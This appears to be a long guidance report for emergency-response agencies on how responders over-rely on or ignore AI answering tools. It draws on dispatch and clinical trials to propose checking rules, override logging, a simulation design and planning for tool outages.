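A tool that asks questions before answering can also lead people to check its answer less. In the chlorine leak, a good tool would ask about the size of the spill before giving a distance. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Two-thirds of its responses broke a requirement that the participant could see on the screen. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their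 preferences. These participants spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52 percent of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39 percent. They were more likely to accept an error when it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about.

The tool still has to ask for missing facts, but its answer should repeat them, as in "Chlorine, small spill, night: 0.9 miles downwind", so that the crew can compare them with what they see. The critical-care dispatchers in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) similarly asked to see the intermediate steps they would have taken themselves to reach the suggested decision.

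Zheng and colleagues also asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed each error. People who said they had noticed the specific error still accepted the faulty paragraph 24 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those who said they had only suspected something was wrong and 92 percent for those who had noticed nothing. These are recollections, and some people may have claimed a suspicion they never had. But rejecting a paragraph also meant writing a request for changes, which is hard for someone who can't say what is wrong. Requiring a reason to override an answer would create the same obstacle.

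### When a check is worth the delay

Some people already adjust their caution to the stakes. In a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found that about 11 percent of users described doing so. An agency can make the judgment in advance, with a rule that compares the harm a check prevents with the delay it causes. A check pays when

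e × s × H > c × t

where e is the chance that the answer contains a critical error, s is the share of errors the check catches, H is the harm from acting on an error, t is the time the check takes in seconds, and c is the cost of one second's delay. Harm and delay can be in any unit as long as it is the same for both.

Suppose that 2 percent of answers are wrong, a check takes 33 seconds and catches 81 percent of errors, and acting on an error does 10,000 units of harm. The catch rate and time come from the passages in the CSIRO experiment, and the other values are invented. The check then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.81 × 10,000 = 162 units of harm per answer. If each second of delay does 1 unit of harm, the check does 33 units and is clearly worthwhile. If each second does 10 units, as it might when gas is already reaching houses, the check does 330 units of harm, which is more than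 it prevents. The harm done and the harm prevented are equal when each second of delay does about 4.9 units.

People also reject right answers, and the full rule has to include that cost:

e × s × H > c × t + (1 − e) × f × R

Here f is the share of right answers that people reject, and R is the loss from rejecting one. If a crew that rejects an answer spends 120 seconds looking it up in the guidebook, R is 120c. With f at 16 percent, needless lookups add about 19 seconds to the average check, and the break-even point drops from 4.9 to 3.1 units per second. Lookups after a wrong answer is rejected add only about 2 seconds to the average check, so the rule leaves them out. If the crew instead relies on a number someone remembers, R could be far higher. Even when each second of delay adds a loss of only 1 unit, the check does more harm than good once R exceeds about 820. A crew that overrides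 an answer should therefore always use a named source.

The table below shows the same calculation for each kind of evidence. For comparison, the last row is for looking up every answer in a guidebook, assuming the lookup catches every error.

| Check | Harm prevented per answer | Average delay, with needless lookups | Net benefit if a second costs 1 | Cost per second at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
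| Full document | 148 | 56 seconds | 92 | 2.6 |
| Three passages | 162 | 52 seconds | 110 | 3.1 |
| Model-written explanation | 80 | 28 seconds | 52 | 2.9 |
| Guidebook every time | 200 | 120 seconds | 80 | 1.7 |

The passages are the best option here, but that depends on the catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44 percent of planted errors. At that rate, the passages would prevent 88 units of harm and would stop being worthwhile once each second of delay caused 1.7 units. When delay does very little harm, as in most planning work, the full guidebook lookup is better than the passages because it catches more errors.

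A more accurate tool also makes each check less useful. If only 0.1 percent of answers contain critical errors, a 33-second check prevents about 8 units of harm and is worthwhile only if acting on an error does more than about 41,000 units of harm, even before counting needless lookups. This is a good reason to focus checks on the answers most likely to be wrong, based on error rates from the agency's own tests. For example, a tool may be wrong far more often about large ammonia spills, which require a second table, than about small chlorine spills. The agency should use the error rate for each kind of question in the rule, not the tool's overall rate.

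The rule also shows when a very short check is worthwhile. If each second counts as 10 units, a three-second glance counts as 30. With a 2 percent error rate, the glance is worthwhile if it catches more than 15 percent of errors, ignoring any right answers it leads people to reject. No published study seems to measure what share of errors responders catch in three seconds, so an agency would have to test this itself.

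t includes only the delay that the check adds. At the chlorine leak, the crew has to clear the first 0.2 miles downwind whether the correct distance is 0.2 or 0.9 miles. If most of the crew starts with the people nearest the leak while one person opens the guidebook, the check adds almost no delay. The agency should look for other tasks in which people can begin with a step that every plausible answer requires.

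### What a second person adds

Hospitals have found that having a second person check an answer often adds little. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Similarly, someone who hears "0.9 miles, right?" before looking at the table is likely to find that number somewhere on the page, even if it belongs to the wrong entry.

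Other hospital results are mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the second check was independent. Proper double-checking might therefore work better than the average result suggests, but it is hard to achieve.

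Long checklists don't seem to help. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of seven double-check items. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent completed any of the other items. A crew at a leak is unlikely to do better with a seven-item list, so the agency should choose the two or three items that matter most.

Reading a message back, with the receiver repeating it and the sender confirming, can catch a misheard number but not one that was wrong on the screen. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found that trauma teams read back only 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 orders for blood. An earlier accident at the hospital had prompted the study. A young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order.

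Repeating a radio message accurately does not supply facts the sender left out. The agency should therefore give critical radio messages a fixed form with a place for every necessary fact, such as "Chlorine, small spill, night. Evacuate or shelter zero point nine miles downwind." A listener who knows the form can notice if "downwind" is missing.

### A procedure for each tempo

The procedure below applies to critical questions. Steps marked "reasoned" in the evidence column follow from the arguments above, but no study cited here has tested them.

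| Step | Call-taker (seconds) | Crew at a leak (minutes) | Planner (hours) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the answer | Nothing extra | One person starts looking in the guidebook | A colleague lists the main points from the plan | Deciding first reduced over-reliance among lay people solving puzzles |
| Check first | Place, then time stamp | Quantity, unit and instruction, then substance and conditions | Time stamp and source, then every quantity and place | Reasoned |
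| Evidence to open | None | The retrieved row, with its edition | The whole document | Tested on lay people without time pressure |
| Second person | Caller repeats the instruction | Compares the guidebook figure, then reads it back by radio | Checks the plan against the sources before release | Mixed results in hospitals |
| Override | One key, which opens the approved script | One tap, which opens the guidebook page | Strike out the claim and return to the source | Reasoned |
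| Log | Automatic | Automatic, with a reason after the incident | Automatic, with a reason at the time | Reasoned |

Responders should first check the items they can compare with something they already know. A call-taker knows where the caller is and what time it is, so a shelter in the wrong town or a road report from yesterday should stand out. They can't verify a quantity in the same way, so the tool should show them only answers that have passed the tested threshold.

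At a leak, the crew checks the quantity in the answer first because a mistake there does the most harm and the unit can quickly reveal one. For example, a downwind distance in feet probably came from the wrong column of the guidebook's table. The crew then compares the substance, spill size and time of day in the answer with the placard and the scene. They check the source last because it takes the longest to open, and the person with the guidebook may already have found the right row.

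The person checking the tool's answer shouldn't see or hear it until they have their own number. If the two numbers agree, the commander uses that number. If they differ, the crew follows the guidebook and logs an override, unless a specialist is available to settle the difference. When only one person is free, they can check the row the tool retrieved, but this is a weaker check because the tool may have retrieved the wrong page.

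Planners should check that the tool used the right source before they check the details, because there is no point in verifying each task against last week's plan. They have time to open the whole document, and should do so for any list or summary that will become an order. One person can check the tool's list for errors while a colleague compares it with their own notes to find omissions.

### Overriding and logging

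A responder should be able to reject an answer with one action, without giving a reason. That action should remove the answer from the screen and open the source that replaces it. It should also alert anyone else using the answer, because someone may already have passed on a number from it by radio.

A vague suspicion can be enough reason to override an answer. In the worked example, opening the guidebook takes 120 seconds. If each second of delay adds 10 units of loss, the lookup adds 1,200, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of a critical error is above 12 percent. At 1 unit per second, the threshold is 1.2 percent. Crews can't estimate such percentages at a leak, but training can teach them to open the guidebook when an answer looks wrong and there is time, rather than spend that time trying to work out why.

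Easier overrides will probably lead people to reject more right answers. The agency should accept some of these rejections, since each usually requires only an extra lookup, but it needs records to see whether responders are rejecting too many right answers or accepting too many wrong ones. For every critical answer, the software should save the question as the responder asked it, the answer as it appeared, the source passages and their editions, the software version, and the times when the answer appeared and when the responder accepted or rejected it. It should also record whether the responder opened the source. After the incident, the crew should add what they did if they rejected the answer, and a specialist should mark whether the answer was right.

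The log has to include accepted answers as well as overrides. A log of overrides alone can show how often people rejected right answers, but it would omit the wrong answers they accepted.

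## Measuring responders and the tool together

Suppose an answering tool gets 98 percent of evacuation distances right in the agency's test, while crews using the guidebook get 90 percent right. Giving the crews the tool won't necessarily raise their score to 98 percent. They will accept some of its wrong answers and reject some of its right ones, and a test of the tool alone doesn't measure how often they do either.

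*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, 16 points above the median for physicians who used it. The researchers suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

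### Three scores on the same questions

An agency needs three scores on the same questions: responders alone, the tool alone, and responders using the tool. Suppose the tool is right in a share a of its answers. Let u be the share of final decisions that are right when the tool is right, and v the share that are right when the tool is wrong. Then

accuracy of responders with the tool = a × u + (1 − a) × v

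Under-reliance lowers u and over-reliance lowers v. If a is 98 percent, u is 97 percent and v is 40 percent, crews with the tool make the right decision 95.9 percent of the time. That is better than the 90 percent they achieve without it, but they still make about twice as many wrong decisions as the tool would alone. Of the 41 wrong decisions in every 1,000, about 29 come from rejecting a right answer and acting on something worse, and 12 from following a wrong answer. If u were 91 percent, crews would be right 90 percent of the time, the same as without the tool.

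### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared dispatchers with and without software assistance on real emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. The software was a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, not a language model that writes answers. It transcribed each call and calculated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the software didn't explain its predictions.

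The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. They could ignore an alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician.

Server outages limited the detector to 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests that an ambulance crew had not witnessed. The detector flagged 85.0 percent of these arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent.

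To find out whether alerts helped, the researchers randomly showed or hid the alert on 5,242 flagged calls. They then removed 4,283 calls that the national registry did not confirm as arrests. They also removed about 300 others, including repeat calls and calls where someone had already started resuscitation. That left 654 arrests:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
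| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, while those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared.

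Alerts may still help. The 2.6-point difference in recognition is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gain, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests without an alert, so recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points even if they had followed every alert. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better when none appeared.

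The trial analysed only arrests that the detector had flagged. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5 percent of these, compared with 77.5 percent of all arrests. This suggests that dispatchers and the detector tended to miss the same calls, although the trial's other exclusions may explain part of the gap. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) cites a later analysis of the detector's errors, in which it often missed arrests when callers described misleading symptoms, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. All of these can also mislead dispatchers, who would benefit more from a second opinion that made different mistakes.

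The trial also can't show what happens when the detector misses an arrest. The detector missed about 167, and a dispatcher who has come to expect alerts might be reassured when none appears.

### Why ignoring an alert can be reasonable

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result largely to dispatchers not following the alerts, and think more training might have helped. But most alerts were false, because cardiac arrest is rare among emergency calls.

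The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. It can be worked out in three steps:

True alerts: 1,110 × 0.850 ≈ 944

False alerts: (169,049 − 1,110) × (1 − 0.974) ≈ 4,366

Positive predictive value: 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

The detector's specificity was 97.4 percent, meaning that it correctly raised no alert on that share of calls without an arrest. There were about 150 such calls for every arrest, so wrongly flagging 2.6 percent of them produced more than four false alerts for each true one. Specificity would have to be about 99.4 percent for half of the alerts to be true. Dispatchers had a specificity of 99.6 percent, and 55.8 percent of the arrests they suspected were real.

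A dispatcher has even less reason to trust an alert that contradicts their own judgment. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers in both groups had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response to patients who weren't in arrest. So only about 3 percent of the alerts that would have changed the response were right, which explains why an experienced dispatcher might ignore one. This figure is rough because the 54 arrests come only from the calls left after exclusions.

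The agency may still want dispatchers to act on the alerts. That would have meant about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, and 2.7 percent more ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Many medical directors might accept that for a condition in which minutes decide survival. They should decide in advance, because a dispatcher in the middle of a call sees only another alert that is probably false. A rule that would send fewer extra ambulances is to have the dispatcher ask again about the patient's breathing whenever an alert appears, and send the full response only if the answer is doubtful. The trial didn't test this rule.

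The same arithmetic applies to an answering tool that warns when an answer may be wrong. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and the warning appears on 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. It will appear on 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so only 14 percent of warnings will be on wrong answers. Crews may learn to ignore the warning even though it flags most errors.

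### A Swedish trial with more willing dispatchers

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a different kind of help at two Swedish dispatch centres from 2021 to 2024. When more low-priority patients were waiting than there were ambulances, the dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software, again a statistical model rather than a language model, marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst, or tied for worst.

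Dispatchers chose correctly in 62.5 percent of 585 situations without the marking and in 68.3 percent of 660 with it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 percent of the time. Dispatchers chose the software's top patient 80.9 percent of the time with the marking and 54.0 percent without it. Always choosing that patient would have been right 72.2 percent of the time.

The improvement is fragile. Spangler and colleagues had to estimate some missing vital signs, and they warn that rerunning the random part of that estimate can change whether the result is significant. They also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the trial was part of a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may sometimes have repeated a comparison when the software didn't show them a marking, which would partly undo the randomisation. Lee and colleagues rate this trial as having a high risk of bias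 and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

Still, the Swedish dispatchers seem to have used much more of what their software could offer. The last column of the table divides the gain people made with the tool by the gain they would have made by always following it:

| Trial | People alone | People with the tool | Tool alone | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues (flagged arrests) | 90.5% | 93.1% | 100% | 27% |
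| Spangler and colleagues (ambulance priority) | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% | 60% |
| Goh and colleagues (written cases) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |

The tool's accuracy alone does not sum up any of the three trials. The detector scored 100 percent because the researchers analysed only arrests it had flagged. Chance could explain the gains in the first and last rows, so the percentages in the last column are only rough.

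### When people follow wrong advice

In these three trials, people lost accuracy mostly by not following good advice. Experiments with planted errors show people following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists on 40 images with a supposed AI that was wrong on 12. By the formula above, inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62 percent of the images, below the 70 percent they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Very experienced radiologists were right on about 71 percent.

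Everyone in that experiment read the images with suggestions, so it can't show how they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared diagnoses made with and without advice. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with no advice.

The experiment closest to the use of an answering tool involved a language model. In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's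 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3 percent. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 23 points. The trial had no group without the course, so it shows that over-reliance persisted despite training but can't show whether training reduced it. It also had no group without the model.

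Half of the cases contained errors, which is far more than an agency would tolerate. If only one case in 50 contained an error, and the error still lowered the score on that case by 23 points, the average score would fall by about half a point, which an agency could easily overlook.

In a follow-up with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, and scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The confidence displays for lay people described earlier did not improve accuracy, but those scores came from the model that wrote the answer. Here, three language models from different families supplied the ratings, and they may have been better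 at spotting errors. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which helped.

A model that makes errors can still improve decisions overall. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with a Google language model and one without. Subspecialists then graded the assessments without knowing which ones were made with the model. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1 percent of assessments made with the model and 24.3 percent of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8 percent and 37.4 percent, respectively.

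The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5 percent of cases, such as an imaging finding that was not in the patient's reports. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that doctors usually identify these hallucinations, but the figure includes only those the cardiologists noticed. Some of the remaining errors may have come from hallucinations they missed, which the researchers could have measured only by planting errors. Many of the researchers work for Google, and the cardiologists weren't treating the patients at the time. Even so, an agency that considered only the experiments with planted errors would reject tools that reduce errors overall.

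### What decides which way people err

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but people seem to respond to how often they have seen a tool be right. Copenhagen's dispatchers worked with alerts that were false four times out of five, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Whether people have already formed an opinion when the advice arrives probably matters too. In Copenhagen, dispatchers had been listening to the caller for about 80 seconds on average when the alert appeared. In Sweden, dispatchers asked for the comparison themselves, and nurses had already judged the patients to be of similar priority, so the dispatchers may have had no strong view for the software to contradict. This is an inference from two trials, neither of which varied the timing of the advice.

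The review *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that how easily people can check the AI's output explains much of the difference between studies. A doctor can quickly look at the part of a scan that software has marked, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial at four stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries on scans and messaged the team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. Liu and colleagues likewise cite work in which people deferred more to AI when its output was harder to verify.

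Experience protects people to some extent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, software marked harmless features of blood vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both with and without AI. But the study had only nine readers, and even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions, so an agency shouldn't assume that senior staff are immune.

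People may also react differently to something the software leaves out than to something it gets wrong. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with it. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent. When it marked a healthy breast as suspicious, the share of patients that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers had chosen difficult ones. The result still suggests that a missing item can do more damage than a false one, because a false mark gives the reader something to examine.

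People over-rely on human advice as well as on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI. Telling crews to distrust AI may therefore help less than giving them a quick way to check its answers.

These patterns suggest that crews are likely to accept an answering tool's occasional wrong answer, because most of its answers will be right and checking them takes effort. Crews are also likely to ignore the tool's warnings, because these will often be false. The same tool can therefore cause both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a study that measures only one could make it look safe.

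### A simulation an agency could run

An agency can't get the numbers for its own tool from the published trials. Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026 and included 18. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. Two of the 18 studies used language models, and both relied on simulated calls or written scenarios. The review left out conference papers and preprints, so it may have missed recent work.

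Research in emergency departments also often evaluates only the tool. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on the past records of 39,375 patients. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) retrospectively evaluated a tool that retrieves guidelines and earlier cases. Such studies can compare a tool's urgency ratings with what happened to patients, but they can't measure what a nurse would do with those ratings.

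An agency can measure this in a simulation. The version below assumes that the tool makes a critical error in 2 percent of answers:

1. Recruit 60 working responders from every shift and level of experience, not just those who like new technology.
2. Take 75 critical questions from real incidents and divide them into three blocks of 25. Each responder answers one block with the usual sources and two with the tool. Rotate the blocks and the order, so that easy questions or practice don't favour the tool.
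3. Run the tool alone on all 75 questions and score its answers.
4. For the simulation, have experts correct every answer the tool will show. Then plant one critical error among each responder's 50, which gives the 2 percent rate.
5. Run the scenarios against the clock and record what each responder does.

The planted errors should be ones the tool made in earlier tests. Some should be omissions, because the mammography results suggest people are especially bad at noticing them. The error should come at a different point for each responder, but always in the second half of the tool questions, after they have had time to get used to correct answers.

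If the tool shows warnings, the simulation should include warnings on correct answers at about the same rate as in the agency's tests. In the example above, each responder would see about five of these false warnings. A simulation in which every warning was true would make the warnings look far more useful than they will be.

Time limits should come from the agency's own call recordings and incident logs. An actor can play the caller, and radio traffic should continue while the responder looks something up. Written cases are easier to run but leave out these conditions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) shows that a more realistic format is possible, since physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. A language model can also help write the scenarios, as in *The Influence of Large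 Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), which used expert-reviewed synthetic cases.

Before the exercise, the agency should tell responders, as it would in real use, how accurate the tool was in testing and that it can be wrong. It should not tell them how many errors to expect. Afterwards it should show them the planted errors and the correct answers, so that nobody leaves remembering a wrong distance. It should never plant errors in live work.

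Scorers should judge what the responder did or said over the radio, not which button they pressed, and they shouldn't know whether the responder had the tool. These are the outcomes to record:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Critical errors in the final action | Share of questions, with and without the tool |
| Over-reliance | Share of planted errors that responders accepted |
| Under-reliance | Share of right answers that responders rejected |
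| Recovery | Share of rejected answers, right or wrong, that led to a correct action |
| Time | Seconds from the question to the correct action |
| Checking | Share of answers for which the responder opened a source |
| Missed deadlines | Share of questions with no action within the limit |

Giving 60 responders one planted error each provides 60 independent chances to catch an error. If 24 responders catch theirs, the catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 28 to 53 percent. With 20 responders and 8 catches, the interval would run from 19 to 64 percent, too wide to be of much use. An agency could plant three errors per responder instead, but people tend to catch more errors when errors are common, and someone who has noticed one will look harder for the next, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

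The study would also produce 1,500 answers without the tool and 3,000 with it. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so applying the earlier correction for near-duplicate questions, with the same modest ρ of 0.1, reduces these to the equivalent of about 440 and 510 independent answers. That is enough to detect a fall in critical errors from 10 to 4 percent, since an 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about 280 independent answers in each condition. At two minutes per question, the exercise would take 150 hours of responders' time. Small agencies would have to share the work with neighbouring agencies, using the same tool and documents.

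The agency can then put the measured u and v into the formula, along with the value of a from its larger test of the tool alone. A low v means the checks aren't catching errors, and the agency should change the display or the procedure. A low u means responders are rejecting correct answers, and more warnings about AI would probably make that worse. If the tool's true error rate is far below 2 percent, the agency should treat the measured catch rate as an upper estimate, because no feasible exercise can reproduce one error in a thousand answers.

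Responders also know they are in an exercise, so they will probably check more carefully than on an ordinary shift. A low catch rate is therefore stronger evidence against relying on their checks than a high catch rate is for relying on them.

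## Preparing for the tool to fail, decline or go out of date

In the simulation described above, the tool works and has current files. On a real shift, the crew at the chlorine leak may get no answer, or an answer from an outdated edition of the guidebook. An agency needs a plan for both cases and should count them when it judges the tool's reliability.

### What each failure looks like

An answering tool can fail to respond, respond slowly, decline to answer, or give a fluent answer from outdated data. Responders see something different in each case:

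| Failure | What appears on the screen | When the responder can tell |
|---|---|---|
| No response | An error message, an empty reply or nothing | At once if there is a message, otherwise after a wait |
| Slow response | A progress symbol or the first few words | Only when the answer arrives, since until then it may look like no response |
| Refusal | A statement that the tool can't answer | At once |
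| Outdated answer | A complete, fluent answer | Only from a date, or from someone who knows of the change |

A fairly small fault can slow a tool down. *LUMEN* (2026), a study of how language-model services recover from faults, simulated the failure of one machine in a cluster. The average wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 1 second to between 4.1 and 4.7 seconds, and each later token took about 230 milliseconds instead of 140. At those speeds, a 50-token answer takes about 16 seconds instead of 8. A commander could wait that long, but a call-taker would probably have moved on before the answer was complete.

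Speed and error messages also depend on which company runs the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted language models over the last three months of 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosting companies gave about 90 percent more output per second than using the developer's own service. They also warn that a service can report a failure with the wrong status code or an empty error message. Software that relies on those codes may then show the responder a blank reply and never start the fallback, the method responders switch to when the tool is unavailable, declines or is not trusted. The researchers work for a company that monitors such services and routes requests between them, so they have an interest in finding differences.

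An outdated answer is the hardest of the four failures to notice, because the other three leave responders with no answer, so they know they must look elsewhere. An outdated distance was once correct, so a colleague's memory or an old guidebook in the truck may confirm it. The confidence score may also be high, because the model copied its source accurately, and the vendor's monitoring will record a fast, successful reply.

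Sometimes an outage elsewhere causes the tool to give out-of-date answers. If a county's shelter feed stops at three o'clock and a shelter closes at five, a tool still using the last copy of the feed at nine will list that shelter as open.

### Availability as part of the accuracy figure

Vendors usually report accuracy for the questions their tool answered, which leaves out any it missed during downtime. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest detector flagged 85.0 percent of arrests in the calls it processed, but downtime limited these to 74.7 percent of all calls. Blomberg and colleagues found that the downtime affected calls about arrests and other calls equally, so across all calls the detector flagged about 0.850 × 0.747 = 63.5 percent of arrests, fewer than the 77.5 percent that dispatchers recognised.

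The dispatchers also couldn't tell when the detector was down. The lack of an alert could mean that the detector had found nothing suspicious, that it wasn't running, or that the researchers had hidden its alert. A deployed tool can avoid this by showing on the screen whether it is running.

For an answering tool, the agency can calculate the share of questions that get a right answer in time:

availability × coverage × accuracy

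If a tool is available for 98 percent of questions, answers 60 percent of those (its coverage), and gets 99 percent of its answers right, it correctly answers about 58 percent of all questions. Such a tool may still be worth having, but the agency has to plan for the other 42 percent.

A promise of 99.9 percent availability over a year allows almost nine hours of downtime, which could all fall on the day of a hurricane. Most AI products for emergency management need a continuous internet connection, as Jensen and colleagues found, so downtime is more likely during a disaster than on an ordinary day. The agency should ask the vendor for the date and length of every outage and compare them with its own busiest days.

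Large technology companies have long outages too. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes a week in November 2026 when a Microsoft failure interrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot worldwide. An agency that used Copilot for answers and Teams to reach its specialists would have lost both at once. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A separate fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

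A language-model service can fail at the provider, where the agency can't fix it, so a second internet line at the agency would not have prevented the Microsoft outage. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in these services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations, all of which can happen at the provider.

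### How emergency centres coped with outages

There seems to be no published account of an emergency centre losing an answering tool during an incident. The closest evidence comes from failures of the systems that carry emergency calls and hold dispatch records.

On 21 October 2026, dispatchers in Oakland, California, found their dispatch software frozen and no calls coming in. About 75 minutes passed before calls went to the county sheriff's dispatchers instead (Barmann, 2026, *911 System Goes Down In Oakland For Unknown Reasons*). *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down* (2026) reports that the police also limited which incidents they responded to. KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption* (2026) traces the outage to damaged fibre-optic and copper lines. The dispatch software and internet came back the next evening, but phone service was still affected (Russell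 and Kirkwood, 2026, *Oakland police computer-aided dispatch back online but phone service still down*). An outage like this could cut off both an online answering tool and phone contact with a specialist.

Vermont's outage lasted much longer. State officials took Valcour, the police dispatch and records system, offline on 17 November 2026 after hearing of a security threat to it. *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026) describes police returning to older systems and, in some places, to paper. Brattleboro's police chief said that responses were no slower but that officers knew less about each call, which made the work more dangerous. The state hoped to have a temporary system by the end of the year. Even if it succeeds, the outage will have lasted about six weeks, and Valcour will have been available for about 88 percent of the year.

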